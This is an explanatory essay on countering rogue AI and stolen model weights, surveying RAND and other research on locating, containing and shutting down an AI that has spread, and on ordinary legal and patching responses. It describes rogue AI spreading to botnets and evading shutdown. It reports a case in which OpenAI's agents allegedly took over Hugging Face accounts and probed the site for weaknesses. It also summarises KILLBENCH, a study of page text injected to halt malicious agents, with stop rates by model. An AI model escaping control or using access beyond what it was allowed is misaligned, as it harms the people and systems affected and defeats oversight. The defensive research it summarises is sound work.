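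In an emergency, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis propose first finding the hardware on which a rogue AI is running, for example through its internet address. In the best case, the AI has reached only a few data centres that the authorities can easily find and shut down. In the worst case, many copies are running on home computers or on a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Watermarks and tools that recognise AI-written text might help locate the AI, but the researchers accept that finding it could be effectively impossible.

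Another set of measures would keep the AI from spreading and gathering resources. Cloud companies, online financial services and websites for hiring freelancers would check customers' identities more strictly or require proof that customers are human. Experts would test important software for flaws in advance, and publicity campaigns would discourage people from helping a rogue AI. A human thief would pass any test of being human. Identity checks at cloud and payment companies are more useful against him, because he may need both services and would leave a trail leading to a person.

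The proposals also include circuit breakers for stock markets, electricity grids and supply chains, which would keep one failure from causing others. Stock exchanges already use something similar when they suspend trading after a sharp fall in prices. Circuit breakers protect against any attacker, even an unidentified one, but a false alarm can interrupt a working service.

The researchers suggest studying whether governments could, as a last resort, shut down parts of the electricity grid, disable electronics over a wide area or use cyber weapons that spread from computer to computer.

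### RAND's study of extreme responses

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), RAND's Michael Vermeer examines what governments could do if an AI had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat to humanity and to the survival of the American government. He chose three responses that could work worldwide and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice: an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and specialised AI tools. He left out local measures such as cutting power to one data centre.

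Vermeer reviewed what is known about the likely effects of each response and listed the assumptions that would have to be true for it to work. He ran no experiments and calls the analysis preliminary.

**Electromagnetic pulse.** The United States would explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth to create pulses that damage electronics on the ground. At its strongest, such a pulse could induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the field tenfold, and large computing facilities may be among the better-shielded buildings.

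One explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The military would have to space them out to let the atmosphere recover. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

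The pulses could also knock out the power and communications that people would need to fight the AI, yet leave some of its shielded machines or backups intact. Vermeer considers this option highly unattractive except in the most extreme circumstances and doubts that all the conditions for success could be met.

**Internet shutdown.** Vermeer considered three ways of stopping internet traffic. The first is to interfere with the system that networks use to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If all the largest network operators withdrew this information at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. But the United States would need to control nearly all these operators, most of which are probably based in other countries.

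A shutdown of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, might be easier to arrange. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of the twelve are based in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the addresses, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. Software can also connect directly to a numerical address, so the shutdown might barely affect a capable AI.

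The third way is to disconnect the cables. There are more than 1,000 internet exchanges, the buildings where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the largest 10 to 20 exchanges and important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but Vermeer thinks a complete physical shutdown could not be done quickly enough to be useful.

Any of these shutdowns could disrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control and industrial equipment. None would remove the AI from computers it had already reached, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

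Vermeer describes two kinds of program that could spread from computer to computer to stop a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would use up the processing power it needs, and a "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete it. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but they are highly speculative. A hunter/killer AI powerful enough to defeat the rogue AI might need so much independence that its makers would lose control of it too.

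Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution, so governments should plan together before a crisis and, above all, prevent one.

Most of these measures would be even less suitable against a thief. An electromagnetic pulse would devastate a region to disable a few chips. Shutting down the internet, or cutting off a single building, would do little against someone designing a weapon. A small-scale version of the hunter is more plausible. Police with a warrant could break into one identified server and delete the stolen weights, which would at least interrupt the thief's work until he restored the model from another drive.

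### Website text that tells a malicious agent to stop

A website's owner may be able to make a visiting AI agent abandon its task, even though they can't switch off the stolen model that runs it. Agents read web pages, and the text can change what they do. Attackers already exploit this by planting instructions in pages, a method called prompt injection. Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, use page text for defence instead. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, measures how often such text stops a malicious agent.

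The researchers gave agents 550 harmful requests to carry out on seven test websites. The requests fell into eight categories, including cybercrime, harassment, collecting personal data and scanning a website for weaknesses. The agents ran on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma4, Qwen3.6 or an "uncensored" Qwen model without the usual safety training. The researchers put the text on the second page each agent visited. They also gave 250 harmless tasks to agents running on GPT-5.2, to see whether the text would stop legitimate users' agents.

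| Text on the page | Malicious agents that stopped, on average | Harmless tasks GPT-5.2 completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard, a text found by automated search | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| A handwritten command to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| A legal warning citing computer-crime and other laws | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| A computer-optimised string of characters | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The middle column counts agents that stopped as soon as they met the text, before doing anything harmful. It leaves out agents that had already refused the request. The highest rate was 98.1 per cent, for AutoGuard against a Grok-4.3 agent that could also see images of the page. Results depended heavily on the model. Averaged over all four texts, the rate was 46.2 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 8.9 per cent for Gemma4. The researchers ran each combination once, so small differences, such as that between AutoGuard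 and the handwritten command, may be due to chance.

Even the best rate would leave a busy website exposed. If 36 malicious agents visited and each independently had a 98.1 per cent chance of stopping, the chance that at least one carried on would be about 50 per cent. The real risk is probably higher, because KILLBENCH assumes that every agent reads the text.

The damage to harmless work is a serious drawback. A shop that put AutoGuard on every page would turn away most customers who shop through an agent. Lee and colleagues suggest putting the text only where misuse would do the most harm, such as payment pages, account settings and tools that export large amounts of data. That would reduce disruption, but customers' agents would still have trouble paying.

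Someone with stolen weights can retrain the model, which an ordinary user of a hosted model can't do. The text works only if the model has learned to respond to it, and further training can change what a model has learned. The legal warning stopped the uncensored Qwen model only 0.16 per cent of the time, but AutoGuard stopped it 39.5 per cent of the time and the handwritten command 36.4 per cent. Removing the usual safety training therefore doesn't remove every response to such texts. But KILLBENCH didn't test a model retrained specifically to resist them, so these rates are weak evidence of how well the texts would work against a determined thief.

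The method works better against criminals who use a model without modifying it. A site owner can install the text without knowing who is attacking or where the weights are, and the text takes effect as soon as an agent reads it. It does not protect against someone who uses a stolen model offline.

### Ordinary responses to a theft

Less drastic responses begin with discovering that someone is using a stolen model. Discovery can be slow even when an AI is running on its developer's own systems, as in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's agents took over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to probe the site as early as 13 May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI disclosed part of this activity in August, but an independent researcher didn't find the probing until September. A developer has no records from a thief's servers,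 so it would depend even more on victims and outside researchers.

Once investigators have traced a stolen copy to a server, they have to decide whether to seize the server immediately or watch the thief first. Seizing it alerts the thief, who may publish the model or move it to another server. Watching him may reveal accomplices and spare copies, but he can keep using the model in the meantime. Police should normally act at once if an attack is under way, and may do better to wait if the model is idle.

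**Closing the thief's cloud accounts** is the fastest response, but it may work only until he rents from another company. The developer should therefore warn all the large cloud companies at the same time and give them whatever it knows about his payment details and methods.

**Prosecution.** A criminal case is slow, but the prospect of prison may deter an employee from stealing the weights. It is unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence officer whose government won't extradite him.

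A government can use sanctions to freeze a foreign company's assets and forbid its own citizens to do business with it, without arresting anyone. This could hurt a company that sells a service based on a stolen model, because it needs customers, banks and chips. An intelligence agency that uses the model in secret needs none of these from the country it stole from. Sanctions also don't disable the model, so their main value is to discourage further thefts.

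**Patching.** Repairing the systems a model could attack is the only one of these responses that works against every copy, including those nobody has found. The developer still has the model, so it can use its own copy to find the flaws the thief's copy is likely to find, much as the organisations in Project Glasswing used Mythos. If the thief has eight chips and the developer uses 8,000, a search that takes the thief a year might take the developer about nine hours, assuming the work divides evenly among the chips.

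After a flaw is found, someone has to write the repair and thousands of organisations have to install it. A cloud company may do so in a day, while a hospital may need months to test the update on its medical equipment. Defenders should start with the systems whose failure would do the most harm, and disconnect those they can't repair in time. Weapons design has nothing comparable to patch, and the nearest equivalent is for suppliers of dangerous materials and equipment to check their customers more carefully.

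All these responses work better if people have practised them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants, playing the American president's senior security advisers, had to work out what a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents meant for national security and recommend a response. A similar exercise about stolen weights could include the developer and the main cloud companies, which would have to act before any minister did. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) also advises developers to prepare rapid, flexible containment measures.

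### How much of the effort should go into prevention

Vermeer and Barnett both put prevention first. Vermeer wants to prevent a catastrophic loss of control because he found no reliable way to end one. Barnett goes further and argues that not training a catastrophically dangerous model would be far less costly than containing it afterwards. For a company that intends to train such a model anyway, prevention means keeping the weights from being stolen.

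Prevention usually deserves more money than response, as a simple example shows. If a theft has a 10 per cent chance of happening in a given year and would cause $1 billion of harm, the expected loss is $100 million a year. Security that halves the chance saves $50 million a year. A response plan that avoids a fifth of the harm saves $20 million a year on its own, or $10 million if the better security is already in place. The plan is still worthwhile if it costs less than it saves. Response could deserve more money than prevention for a model that is dangerous mainly because of its hacking skills, since rapid patching might avoid much more than a fifth of the harm.

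Slowing a thief by even a few months is also useful, because a stolen model doesn't stay ahead of others for long. If open-weight models will match it in six months, and the thief spends two months getting it to work and another replacing closed accounts, he loses half his lead. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,700 in three years.

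The same progress limits what a delay can achieve, because within a few years many more people may be able to train a similar model without stealing one. A delay therefore protects hospitals and electricity companies only if they use the time to repair their systems.

Prevention also can't help against a dangerous model that someone has already published. The forum post *hardening against ai takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that if defenders could stop even a superintelligent AI from doing harm, they would be protected from hostile states, criminals and open-weight models as well as from rogue AI. That is a good reason to invest in defence, but it sets a very high standard. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) more modestly recommends that governments strengthen critical infrastructure and use AI responsibly in cyber defence. An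 electricity company that strengthened its systems would also be safer from ordinary hackers, so the money would not be wasted even if no one ever stole a model.

The balance between preventing theft and limiting the harm afterward should depend on what the model can do. If it is mainly good at hacking, defenders should spend heavily on both security and patching, because they can repair many of the flaws it would exploit. If it could help a small group make a biological weapon, nearly all the effort should come before the theft, because a single copy may be enough and software updates can't protect people from a disease.
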